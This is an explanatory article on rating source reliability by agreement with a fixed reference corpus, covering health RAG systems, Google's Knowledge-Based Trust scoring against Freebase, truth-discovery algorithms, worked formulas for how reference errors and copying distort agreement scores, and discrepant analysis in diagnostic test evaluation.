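# Judging source reliability by agreement with a fixed reference corpus

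## What does it mean to judge a source against a fixed corpus?

Judging a source against a fixed reference corpus means choosing a body of text or facts beforehand, treating it as correct, and rating other sources by how well they agree with it. Search engines, fact-checking programs and AI systems that answer questions from web pages use some version of this method because they read pages that anyone can publish and have to assess which ones are reliable.

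Suppose a person asks such a system whether ibuprofen can worsen COVID-19, and the system finds three websites. One warns that it can, another reports no sign of harm, and the third calls the question open and recommends a different painkiller. The system looks up ibuprofen and COVID-19 in a collection of medical journal articles that its builders trust, compares each website with what those articles report, and ranks the closest match first. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025) built a system of this kind in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, using PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles, as the trusted collection. The ibuprofen question comes from one of their two test sets, which gives the answer as "no".

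A *source* is anything that makes claims and can be rated, such as a web page, a website, a newspaper, a person or a document. Its *reliability*, or accuracy, is the probability that a claim it makes is true. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), which presents a method for scoring websites against a database of facts, defines a site's accuracy in nearly the same way, as the probability that the site gives the right value for a fact, given that it gives any value. This definition doesn't penalize a page for stating few facts. Readers and programs can't observe reliability directly, so they estimate it. *Trust* means that estimate, which may be higher or lower than the source's actual reliability.

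The *reference corpus* is the fixed set of texts or facts that the system treats as trusted, here the medical articles. The *agreement score* is a fraction:

agreement score = claims that match the reference ÷ claims the reference can check

Suppose the first website makes twelve claims. The articles address eight of them and match two, so the site scores 2/8, or 0.25. The second site makes ten claims. The articles address five and match all five, so it scores 1. The third site makes twenty claims. The articles address only one and match it, so this site also scores 1, even though its other nineteen claims are unrated.

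### Why a program needs a shortcut

A search system cannot rate the three sites directly, by finding out whether ibuprofen harms people with COVID-19, because that takes patients, doctors and months, and the system has only seconds. A program cannot test most claims on the web and can only compare them with other text. There are also too many claims for people to check. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, grows by three to five billion pages a month.

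*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, cites earlier research showing that readers fall back on rules of thumb when evaluating a source takes too much effort. It also describes *lateral reading*, the advice to leave a page and look for independent evidence elsewhere. An agreement score automates part of that advice, but its builders choose in advance which corpus to check against.

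The problem grew when language models began to read the web. What a model learns in training ends at the date of training, and a model that relies on that knowledge alone sometimes makes things up. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which the system searches a collection for documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Early RAG systems typically searched once per question. *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrieval for search agents, describes the next step, in which the model searches, examines what it finds, and searches again. Agents that browse the web for long research tasks now repeat a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Every pass brings in more sources to rate, and a bad source early on can misdirect later searches.

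Google's AI Overviews, the summaries generated with RAG above its search results, reach 2.5 billion users a month. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) point out that the model now chooses and evaluates sources instead of the user, and that users rarely check a summary against its sources. In their audit of 3,611 health questions, the summaries cited only 44.4% of the pages among the top five ordinary results, so the model's selection of sources differed considerably from that of Google's ranking.

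### Signals from inside and outside a source

An agreement score depends on a source's content. Dong and colleagues call such signals endogenous, and contrast them with exogenous signals such as hyperlinks and browsing history. Those exogenous signals mostly measure popularity, and gossip websites tend to score highly on links. Reputation, ownership, the author's credentials and the source's past record also come from outside the text.

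Signals from outside the reference corpus take little effort to use, and they work on topics the corpus doesn't cover. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source. On 120 health documents, precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. They assumed that labels on the documents reveal which sources have low credibility, but a dishonest publisher would try to prevent this.

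Language models respond to outside signals even without being programmed to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. The facts were equally plausible, so only the source could influence the answer. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, although simply repeating a claim from a less favoured source could reverse the preference.

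A publisher's standing does not establish how carefully a page was prepared. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, coded 615 sources that ChatGPT cited for 100 health questions. About 76% came from established institutions, which they defined to include Wikipedia and news outlets. Yet 64.7% of all the cited pages named no author and 60.8% listed no references. The study did not compare these pages with ones ChatGPT left uncited, so it cannot show that ChatGPT cited pages because of the institution's name.

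A source's past record is a mixed case because it lies outside the page being judged, but someone had to check earlier claims to build it. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rate a website from its dated articles and give recent ones more weight. An article three years older than the newest gets a quarter of the newest one's weight. They designed the method with new websites in mind, which have no reputation yet, so a rater has little to judge except their content.

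### Agreement, resemblance, consistency and truth

A *resemblance score* measures how similar a document's wording is to that of the reference corpus, regardless of what either one claims. "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19" and "ibuprofen does not worsen COVID-19" share most of their words, so they resemble each other closely, but an agreement score should place them at opposite ends of its scale.

Developers of language models filter training text on a large scale by its resemblance to a reference corpus. Albalak and colleagues describe one common filter, a classifier trained to distinguish a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered web pages. It scores new pages by how much they resemble the reference corpus. Another filter uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia and marks down paragraphs to which the model assigns low probability. Neither filter checks facts, so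 either can pass a false paragraph written in an encyclopedic style or reject a true one written in a regional dialect. The survey also describes a test on high school newspapers, in which a filter of this type gave better scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

Real systems often blend the two measures. In Upadhyay and Viviani's system, a search of PubMed Central yields the ten sentences closest to the question. A language model condenses them into a digest of 64 words with references, and the program compares every web page with the digest. It computes a stance value between 0 and 1 for how far the page supports the digest, and a cosine value, also between 0 and 1, for how similar the two texts are. The factual accuracy score F is a weighted sum:

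F = 0.65 × stance + 0.35 × cosine

A page that contradicts the digest in the digest's own technical vocabulary might have a stance of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.38. A page that mildly supports the digest in everyday words, with a stance of 0.4 and a cosine of 0.3, scores lower, at 0.365. These stance and cosine values are invented, but the weights are the final tuned values.

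Consistency, by contrast, needs no reference. A website that gives two different figures for the safe dose of a drug for the same patient must be wrong at least once, but a website that always gives the same figure may still be wrong every time. Philosophers call the wider property of claims that fit together and support one another *coherence*. They disagree about whether coherence gives a reason for belief or whether only a reliable record does.

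None of these measures tests truth directly. Upadhyay and Viviani write that their score only approximates truth, and the credibility labels in their test sets are also proxies for truthfulness. Agnoli and colleagues checked whether statements in AI Overviews were supported by the pages they cited, and separately graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. How closely an overview followed its sources was unrelated to how accurate it was. Their study compared answers with their sources, rather than sources with a trusted corpus, but in both cases the value of a match depends on how reliable the reference text is.

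### Three kinds of reference

The most exact reference is a database of facts. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, attribute and value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A claim in that form either matches the database or does not. But most of what a health page says does not fit into triples, so the database cannot check it, and a program that turns sentences into triples adds mistakes of its own.

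A collection of documents covers more, but a person or model has to interpret it. In one example from Upadhyay and Viviani, the question was whether 5G antennas cause COVID-19. The key sentence from PubMed Central was about people's reasons for refusing vaccination and reported no statistically significant difference between their average answers. The language model summarized this as saying that no statistically significant evidence supports a link between 5G and the pandemic. That conclusion is right, but the cited sentence does not support it. The prompt had told the model to use no extra knowledge, but Upadhyay and Viviani concede that such an instruction cannot fully keep a model from drawing on its training.

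That trained-in knowledge is the remaining kind of reference, and systems often use it implicitly. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the web pages that AI systems cite. To grade factual accuracy, the model received the user's question, the page's address and text, and a scale on which a 4 means that the page "aligns with consensus" and a 1 means that it is demonstrably false. It received no documents to compare the page with, so its judgment of the consensus had to come from its weights or from cues on the page, such as citations.

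Using a model this way saves the work of building a corpus, but nobody can look up what the reference contains. Asking several models is a weak safeguard. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit in which nine language models rated websites from prior knowledge. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but at only 0.50 with human experts' ratings, which suggests that the models share some errors.

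### What "fixed" means

A reference is fixed with respect to a source if nothing the source says can change it. It need not be frozen. PubMed Central grows all the time, but the owner of a health website cannot alter it by publishing another page on that website. (Researchers also use "fixed corpus" for something else. BrowseComp-Plus, a test that *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes, has search agents work in an unchanging set of documents so that the comparison between them is fair. That set is a place to search and not a standard of truth.)

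Some reference corpora are more fixed than others. One version of Dong and colleagues' method uses Freebase only to set the starting estimate of each site's accuracy, then revises those estimates using the claims of all the sites. Google announced in August 2022 that its search engine could check the highlighted words in a featured snippet, the answer box above the results, against other high-quality sources on the web. This reference changes whenever those sources change, and a site that counts as high-quality helps form the consensus that other sites must match.

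A model's weights don't change while it reads, and Jin and colleagues note that they stay as training left them even when a website later corrects itself. But a document can still change the model's answers, overriding knowledge that could have exposed the document's error. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that this happened in most cases when two models were tested on questions they could answer correctly unaided. After reading a document with a wrong answer, and with permission to use their own knowledge, a Qwen model still answered correctly in only 8.2% of cases and a Llama model in 12.0%.

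## How can websites be scored against a database of facts?

Dong and colleagues at Google developed Knowledge-Based Trust (KBT), a method that scores websites by how accurate their facts are. They tested it on 2.8 billion claims from more than two billion web pages. The basic version infers which claims are true from the web itself, without a set of trusted answers. A second version first compares each site with Freebase, a fact database that Google ran at the time.

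### Turning pages into triples

Before a program can compare a page with a database, it must convert the page's sentences into the database's format. Freebase stores facts as triples of subject, *predicate* (the attribute) and value, such as (Tom Cruise, birth date, 3 July 1962). The subject and predicate together form a *data item*, which works like a question, and the value is the page's answer. Two pages conflict when they give different values for the same data item.

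Dong and colleagues used 16 programs, called extractors, to pull triples out of web pages. An extractor should obtain three triples from the sentence "Tom Cruise is an American film actor and producer", one for his nationality and two for his professions. It has to find the words that state a fact, identify the person or thing they are about, and match the words to a predicate in Freebase.

Extractors often fail at one of these steps. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a companion paper on an earlier version of the data, reports on a random sample of 25 false triples. In 44% of them, the extractor had misread which words stated the fact, for instance by taking part of an album's name for the artist. In 44%, it had confused two entities, such as the novel *Les Misérables* and the Broadway show. In 20%, the predicate was wrong. Some triples had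 several of these errors. Only one triple (4%) came from a mistake on the page itself. A score that counted every false triple against the website would therefore mostly measure extractor errors.

### Estimating facts and sources together

Suppose for now that extraction is perfect. The simplest way to choose between conflicting claims is to count the pages that make each one, but this gives inaccurate pages as much weight as accurate ones. KBT weights pages by their accuracy, which is also unknown. Estimates of page accuracy and of whether claims are true depend on each other, because a page is accurate if its claims are true, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears on accurate pages.

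The model assumes that every data item has one true value and *n* false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and gives each false value with probability (1 − A)/n.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with Barack Obama's nationality. Of eight web pages, four give it as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Let every page have an accuracy of 0.6, and let there be ten false values. If USA is the true value, a page states it with probability 0.6. If USA is false, a page states it with probability 0.4/10, or 0.04. Each page that states USA therefore multiplies the weight of that value by 0.6/0.04, which is 15. The general formula for this factor is nA/(1 − A). The weights are:

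- USA, on four pages: 15⁴ = 50,625
- Kenya, on two pages: 15² = 225
- the nine values that no page states: 1 each, or 9 in total

Dividing each weight by the sum of 50,859 gives USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004. A plain count of the six pages would give USA only 0.67. The model gives a higher figure because it treats the pages' errors as independent, and independent errors rarely produce the same false value. It therefore overrates a claim that several pages have copied from one another.

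To find the accuracies as well, the program works in a loop:

1. It gives every source the same starting accuracy, by default 0.8.
2. It computes the probability of each value, as in the Obama example.
3. It resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the source's claims.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Dong and colleagues ran five rounds.

Suppose one of the Kenya pages makes four other claims, each with a probability of 0.9. (These four claims are invented for illustration.) Its new accuracy is the average of 0.004 and the four 0.9s, or 0.72, and its factor in the next round is about 26. A page that states USA and makes the same four other claims gets an accuracy of 0.92 and a factor of about 113. An accuracy of 1/11 gives a factor of 1, because a page that picks at random among eleven values provides no evidence.

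Loops like this predate KBT and belong to a field called truth discovery, or fact-finding. An early example is TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007). *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)* (Pasternack and Roth, 2010) describes its basic form. A source's trust is the average belief in its claims, and the belief in a claim is one minus the product of its sources' chances of being wrong. Two sources with a trust of 0.8 thus give their shared claim a belief of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. KBT took its (1 − A)/n model from a 2009 paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava. The 3-Estimates algorithm of 2010 also estimated how hard each claim was, so a source earned more trust for correctly stating the population of a city than that of Mars. KBT does not adjust for difficulty, which affected its results.

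### Separating a page's errors from an extractor's

In the full Obama example, five extractors of differing quality read the eight pages. Together they produce 12 triples for USA, 12 for Kenya and 2 for North America. Earlier methods treated each combination of page and extractor as a separate source, so USA and Kenya would look equally likely if all those sources started with the same accuracy.

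KBT adds a second layer, which estimates whether a page states a triple before the program estimates whether the triple is true. For each extractor, it uses R, the probability that the extractor finds a triple that is on the page, and Q, the probability that it produces a triple that is not on the page. When the extractor produces the triple, the program adds ln(R/Q) to the evidence that the page states it. Otherwise it adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative.

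| Extractor | R | Q | Added if it produces the triple | Added if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| E2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| E3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| E4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| E5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

E5 is equally likely to extract a triple whether or not the page contains it, so its output provides no evidence. E1 to E4 all extract USA from the first page. Their evidence adds up to 11.7, which corresponds to a probability of almost 1 that the page contains the USA triple. E5 extracts Kenya from the same page, but the other four do not, which brings the total for Kenya to about −10, a probability of almost 0.

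The seventh page doesn't mention Obama's nationality, but E3 and E5 both extract Kenya from it. E3 is a good extractor, so its extraction adds 2.8 to the total. E1 almost never misses a triple, so its failure to find this one subtracts 4.6. Smaller deductions for E2 and E4 bring the total to −2.65, which means the probability that the page gives his nationality as Kenya is 0.07.

After this step the program is back to roughly four pages for USA and two for Kenya. It also uses the new probabilities to score the source:

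accuracy = sum of (probability that the source states the triple × probability that the triple is true) ÷ sum of (probability that the source states the triple)

A triple that is probably an extraction error has almost no effect on this average, so the first page keeps its good score despite E5's error. The program also re-estimates each extractor's quality in every round.

Many pages yield too few triples to score. In the Google data, 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five. One variant of KBT therefore merges small sources. It first pools triples with the same predicate across a site's pages and then, if necessary, pools all the site's predicates. It also splits very large sources, mainly to save computing time.

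### Where Freebase enters

The loop itself needs no trusted answers. It relies on many pages stating the same facts and on accurate pages tending to agree. If most pages repeat the same false value, the loop can settle on that value and raise those pages' scores.

Freebase still affects the method before scoring begins, because extractors can record only claims that use its entities and predicates. In the fusion paper, Dong and colleagues also trained the text extractors on Freebase triples to find the phrases that typically express a predicate.

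In KBT's second version, Freebase also supplies the starting accuracies. Each source starts with the share of its checkable triples that Freebase marks as true, which is an agreement score as defined earlier, rather than with 0.8. The loop then recalculates accuracy from all of a source's triples, including those that Freebase cannot check, so a source that starts with a low accuracy can still end with a higher one. In practice the starting values may matter a great deal. The fusion paper reports that when the program started from Freebase, the probabilities of triples changed little even between the first two rounds.

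Pasternack and Roth wrote trusted knowledge as logical rules, and their program adjusted its belief scores to fit the rules after every round. In one test, they used texts by mostly American journalists and British writers, and counted each author's spelling of a word as a claim that the spelling was correct. The program had to pick the British spellings of 694 words. American spellings were far more common, and one of their algorithms, PooledInvestment, chose the British form only 9.65% of the time. Supplying 100 correct British spellings did not help. But when they added a rule that linked related words, so that "colour" supported "colourful", accuracy rose to 80.68%. When they applied the same knowledge only once, after the last round, accuracy was 29.95%.

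A small reference can thus overcome a large majority if the program can extend it to claims it doesn't cover, but the program can also extend mistakes. In a test on city populations, Pasternack and Roth used the rule that cities grow over time, which is often false. Applying the rule in every round lowered the accuracy of their Investment algorithm from 87.99% to 85.39%, while applying it once at the end raised accuracy to 89.29%.

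### When a correct fact counts as false

To compute starting accuracies, the program must decide which triples count as false, and Freebase lists only facts that its editors consider true. Treating every missing triple as false would be too harsh because Freebase has many gaps, especially on obscure subjects. Dong and colleagues instead used the *local closed-world assumption*, which has three parts:

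- If a triple is in Freebase, it counts as true.
- If it is missing but Freebase has another value for the same data item, it counts as false.
- If Freebase has no value for the data item, the triple gets no label.

Suppose Freebase lists one child for an actor, and a news site correctly reports the birth of a second. Because Freebase already has a value for the actor's children, the new triple counts as false and lowers the site's starting accuracy. An outdated site that mentions only the first child is not penalized. If Freebase had listed no children, the news site's triple would have received no label and would not have lowered its starting accuracy.

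The fusion paper contains evidence that such errors occur. Dong and colleagues checked the original web pages for 20 triples that their program had given a probability of 1.0 but the rule had marked false. Ten of the triples were correct. Five of these gave additional values that Freebase lacked, three were more specific than Freebase's value (New York City instead of USA, for example) and two were more general. Of the other ten, one was a case where Freebase was plainly wrong, one was hard to judge and eight were extraction errors. The sample came from the triples where the program and the labels disagreed most strongly, so it doesn't show that half of all "false" labels are wrong.

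Dong and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that most predicates have only one or two true values in practice. In their labelled data, only 3% of data items had two correct triples among those extracted. They concede that the labels used for this count may miss true values.

In the KBT study, the rule labelled 0.74 billion triples, or 26% of the total, and marked 20% of those as true. Simple plausibility checks identified another 0.56 billion triples as false, for example because they gave an athlete's weight as more than 1,000 pounds.

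### How well the scores worked

KBT could score only the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites with at least five correctly extracted triples, about 6% of the pages and a fifth of the sites in the data.

To test the method, Dong and colleagues ranked triples by their estimated probability and compared the ranking with the Freebase labels and plausibility checks. *Precision* is the share of triples above a cut-off that are true, and *recall* is the share of all true triples that lie above it. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the ranking as a single number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

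| Version | Every source starts at 0.8 | Sources start from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.454 | 0.630 |
| Two layers | 0.439 | 0.693 |
| Two layers, with merging and splitting | 0.449 | 0.631 |

Without Freebase, the second layer brought the probabilities closer to the labels but didn't improve the ranking. Starting from Freebase improved all three versions and raised the two-layer version's score from 0.439 to 0.693.

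But the starting values and the test draw on the same labels. The KBT paper describes no set of labels held back for testing, and the fusion paper states that its labels served both purposes. For example, if a source has a single triple and Freebase marks it as true, the source gets a starting accuracy of 1, so the program rates the triple as almost certainly true. The test then counts this as a correct prediction, even though the program had already used that label.

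In the fusion paper, the gain grew with the number of Freebase labels used in the starting values. The area was 0.499 with none of the labels, 0.511 with a tenth, 0.550 with half and 0.589 with all of them. More labels would also help a method that was tested fairly, so this rise doesn't prove that the overlap caused the gain. But with a tenth of the labels, when most of the test was still new to the program, the gain was only 0.012. Dong and colleagues write that starting from Freebase overfits when the sources are small. After they had improved the program in other ways, adding the Freebase start raised the area only from 0.552 to 0.557.

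In the KBT study, too, the gain was largest for the version with the smallest sources. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data on such sources, which makes a good starting value most useful there. Overlapping labels would produce the same pattern, and only a test on separate labels could distinguish the two explanations. The figure of 0.693 therefore shows that the program can reproduce labels it has already used, and probably overstates how well the method would judge other facts.

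Separate labels from Freebase would still leave most triples untested. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve truth discovery methods and found, in experiments on synthetic data, that an answer key with few entries biases their evaluation.

Dong and colleagues also checked KBT scores by hand, without relying on Freebase labels. They drew 100 random websites with scores above 0.9 and examined ten triples from each. A site passed if at least nine triples were true, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine concerned the site's main topics, and enough were nontrivial. Of the 100 sites, 85 passed. Twelve failed because too many of their triples were trivial, such as a site about Hindi films whose triples mostly state that the films are in Hindi. The other reasons for failure were extraction errors and irrelevant topics, and no site failed because its facts were false.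 This is good evidence that high-scoring sites tend to have correct facts. However, Dong and colleagues did not check low-scoring sites this way, so it is unclear how many of those would also have passed.

Google's PageRank measures a page's importance based on the links to it. Only 20 of the 85 sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 2,000 random websites, KBT and PageRank scores were almost unrelated, so KBT can find accurate sites that few others link to.

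Popular sites can also score badly. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by KBT. Because 52% of all scored websites had a KBT above 0.8, a gossip site could score 0.8 and still be in the bottom half. The scores also reflect only claims that fit Freebase's predicates, such as birthplaces and professions, and much gossip doesn't fit them.

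### What became of the score and of Freebase

Google said in 2015 that it did not use KBT to rank search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015) reported that John Mueller, who answered website owners' questions for the company, called it "just a research paper" that March. Communications of the ACM's *True or False?* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company had no specific plans to build KBT into products.

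Later statements also suggest that Google does not use such a score. TechSpot's *Google presents its anti-fake news system in detail* quotes a Google white paper saying that its algorithms "do not make subjective determinations about the truthfulness of webpages". This does not rule out a score, since a comparison with a database might not count as "subjective". But Google's example of how it recognizes trusted sources is the number of quality pages that link to a page, the kind of signal that KBT was meant to supplement. The consensus check that Google added to featured snippets in 2022 is closer to KBT, but it tests the highlighted words of a single answer, and the announcement mentions no accuracy score for whole websites.

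Freebase closed soon after the KBT study. In *Announcement*, Douglas (2014) told users that Google would wind down the database and help transfer its contents to Wikidata, a similar project run by the Wikimedia Foundation. Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015, when it held more than three billion facts about almost 50 million entities. Google still offers copies through *Data Dumps* but describes them as substantially out of date. Scoring websites against these copies today would penalize sites for reporting changes since 2015.

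*From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Wikidata community decided Freebase's quality was too low for a direct import. One Freebase entry classified the city of Boston as a person. Most facts lacked references, and Douglas noted that a significant portion had come from Wikipedia.

To find references, the team used Knowledge Vault, the Google project whose extractors had also produced the triples for KBT. They found that the pages it supplied usually stated the facts, and that the facts were usually accurate. But many of the pages were social network profiles, shopping reviews or file-sharing sites, which Wikidata does not accept as reliable references. Its editors wanted sources that readers could rely on, and a few correct facts were not enough to show that a page was reliable.

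Freebase was meant to store true facts, while Wikidata stores claims, which can carry references and can contradict one another. For example, it can include two countries' conflicting accounts of a border. Anyone scoring websites against Wikidata would first have to decide which statements to treat as true.

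## What does an agreement score measure when the reference has errors?

Any large reference corpus contains mistakes. Freebase, for example, classified Boston as a person. Scoring by agreement penalizes a source for getting such a fact right and rewards it for repeating the mistake, so the score depends on the reference's accuracy as well as the source's. If the two make their errors independently, a short formula recovers the source's accuracy from the score, but the formula usually overestimates that accuracy if the source copies from the reference or tends to make the same mistakes.

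### The expected score

Let *s* be the probability that the source is right about a claim, and *r* the probability that the reference is right. As in Dong and colleagues' model, every question has one true answer and *n* equally likely false ones.

The source and the reference can match in two ways. Both may be right, which has probability sr. Or both may be wrong and give the same false answer, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − r)/n. The expected agreement score *a* is the sum:

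a = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)/n

Let q stand for (1 − r)/n, which is the score of a source that is always wrong. The formula then becomes a = q + s(r − q), and solving for s gives the source's accuracy:

s = (a − q)/(r − q)

Suppose the reference is right 90% of the time and each question has ten false answers. Then q is 0.01, and the expected score is 0.01 + 0.89s. A perfect source scores 0.90, because it contradicts the reference wherever the reference is wrong. A source that is right 60% of the time scores 0.544, and the inverted formula recovers its accuracy as (0.544 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.60.

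The raw score understates the accuracy of any independent source that does better than random guessing. It still ranks independent sources correctly if their claims are equally hard, because the score rises steadily with s.

To use the inverted formula, a rater needs a value for r, which usually means checking a sample of the reference by hand, as researchers have done for Wikipedia. A rater who treats the raw score as the source's accuracy implicitly assumes that r is 1. Chance errors in the score also have a larger effect on the estimate of s when the reference is poor. If the measured score is off by 0.05, the estimate is off by about 0.06 when r is 0.9, but by 0.11 when r is 0.5.

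### When the source contradicts the reference

Consider an independent source that is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 claims, it can be expected to contradict this reference on 144.5:

- On 95, the source is right and the reference is wrong.
- On 45, the reference is right and the source is wrong.
- On 4.5, both are wrong in different ways.

When the source and the reference disagree, the source is therefore right in 95 of 144.5 cases, or about 66%, but the agreement score counts all 144.5 as source errors.

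Whenever s is greater than r, the source is more likely than the reference to be right about a disputed claim. A source exactly as accurate as this reference would score 0.811, so an independent source that scores between 0.811 and 0.90 is probably more accurate than the reference. But a rater who took the raw score at face value would conclude that the source is wrong at least a tenth of the time.

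### Copying

A source that copies every claim from the reference is right only 90% of the time, but it scores 1.00 and outranks the perfect source. The inverted formula gives the copying source an accuracy of 1.11. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the rater can tell that something is wrong. An independent source can score above 0.90 here only by chance.

Partial copying may give no such warning. Suppose a source copies half its claims from the reference and is right about 60% of the rest. The copied half always matches the reference and the other half matches 54.4% of the time, so the source scores 0.772. The inverted formula gives an accuracy of 0.856, but the true accuracy is 0.75, the average of 0.9 for the copied half and 0.6 for the rest.

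| Source | Agreement score | Estimate from the formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, always right | 0.900 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent, right 95% of the time | 0.856 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 0.544 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Copies half, right about 60% of the rest | 0.772 | 0.856 | 0.75 |
| Copies everything | 1.000 | 1.11 | 0.90 |

A shared mistake is the best evidence of copying. An independent source that is right 95% of the time gives any particular false answer with probability 0.05/10, or 0.005, while a full copier always repeats the reference's false answer. Copying therefore makes a shared false answer 200 times as likely, but a shared true answer only 1/0.95, or 1.05, times as likely. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) applies this principle to pairs of websites. In one of its examples, two sources agree on four US state capitals, all correct,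 and each match adds only 0.01 to the evidence for copying.

Detecting copying through shared mistakes works poorly when the reference is good. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. It fails completely if the rater treats every answer in the reference as true, because then no match can count as a shared mistake. One way around this is to check which sources still repeat errors that the reference's editors have since corrected.

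A source can also match the reference because both copied from somewhere else. *Data Fusion* (2015) calls this copying too, defining it as two sources deriving the same data, directly or through others, from a common source. Much of Freebase came from Wikipedia, so a website that copied Wikipedia would match many Freebase entries without using Freebase.

Copying is common among websites that serve data from databases. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found several groups of such sites with nearly identical data. One group took its data from a market data company and was 92% accurate, but another was only 75% accurate. Some sites were openly connected, for instance by displaying another site's logo, but others could be linked only by their matching data. When the study treated the most common answer as true, keeping only one site from each group raised the accuracy of those answers from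 86.4% to 92.7% in one subject area.

Knowledge-Based Trust does not account for websites that copy data from other websites. Dong and colleagues note that some do, but say that copy detection did not yet work for billions of sources.

### Shared errors without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying each other. An encyclopedia's editors and a blogger who has never read the encyclopedia may both believe a popular misconception. Laboratory tests can similarly share errors. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* treats two chlamydia tests as possibly correlated because both look for the bacterium's DNA.

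The effect on the score follows from a simple identity, which holds whether or not the errors are independent. The agreement score and the source's accuracy both include the claims on which source and reference are right. The score also includes the errors that the source repeats, while accuracy includes the errors that it corrects, meaning the claims that it gets right and the reference gets wrong. Therefore:

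agreement score − accuracy = share of claims where the source repeats the reference's error − share where it corrects one

The score exceeds the source's accuracy only if the source repeats more of the reference's errors than it corrects.

Suppose the reference is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claims. A source makes the same mistake on 60 of them and gets the other 40 right. Of the 900 claims the reference gets right, the source gets 760 right. Its accuracy is 0.80, but it matches the reference on 820 claims and scores 0.82. An independent source of the same accuracy would score 0.722. The inverted formula gives an accuracy of 0.91 for a score of 0.82, so shared errors can distort its estimate as badly as copying does.

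### Imperfect standards in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes. They describe a test by two figures that require knowing who has the disease: its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative.

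The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such tests before companies can sell them. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an invented example in which 220 people each take a new test and an imperfect comparison test, which serves as the reference. A third method, assumed to be correct, establishes who has the disease.

| New test | Comparison test | People | With the disease | Without it |
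|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%, but both are wrong about 7 of them. The new test is right about 212 people. By the identity above, agreement is very close to accuracy here because the new test repeats 7 of the comparison test's 15 errors and corrects the other 8. The high overall figure does not show that the new test misses 7 of the 51 people with the disease, a sensitivity of only 86.3%.

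Some researchers try to correct the comparison test's errors with *discrepant analysis*, also called discrepant resolution. They retest only the people on whom the two tests disagree. If the retest contradicts the comparison test, they replace the comparison test's result with the retest result. In FDA's example, they would retest nine people and find the new test right about eight. Agreement would rise to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. The apparent sensitivity would be 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, but the true sensitivity is 86.3%. The seven people on whom both tests are wrong would not be retested, because the tests agree on them.

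Retesting only the cases where a test disagrees with the reference can raise the agreement score but not lower it, because the matches are never rechecked. The FDA notes that even replacing the retest with a coin flip would improve the apparent result. A fact-checker would introduce the same bias by examining only a website's disagreements with the reference and giving the site credit whenever it turned out to be right.

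*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Some studies still report figures revised this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 conflicting results, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated conflicting results but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

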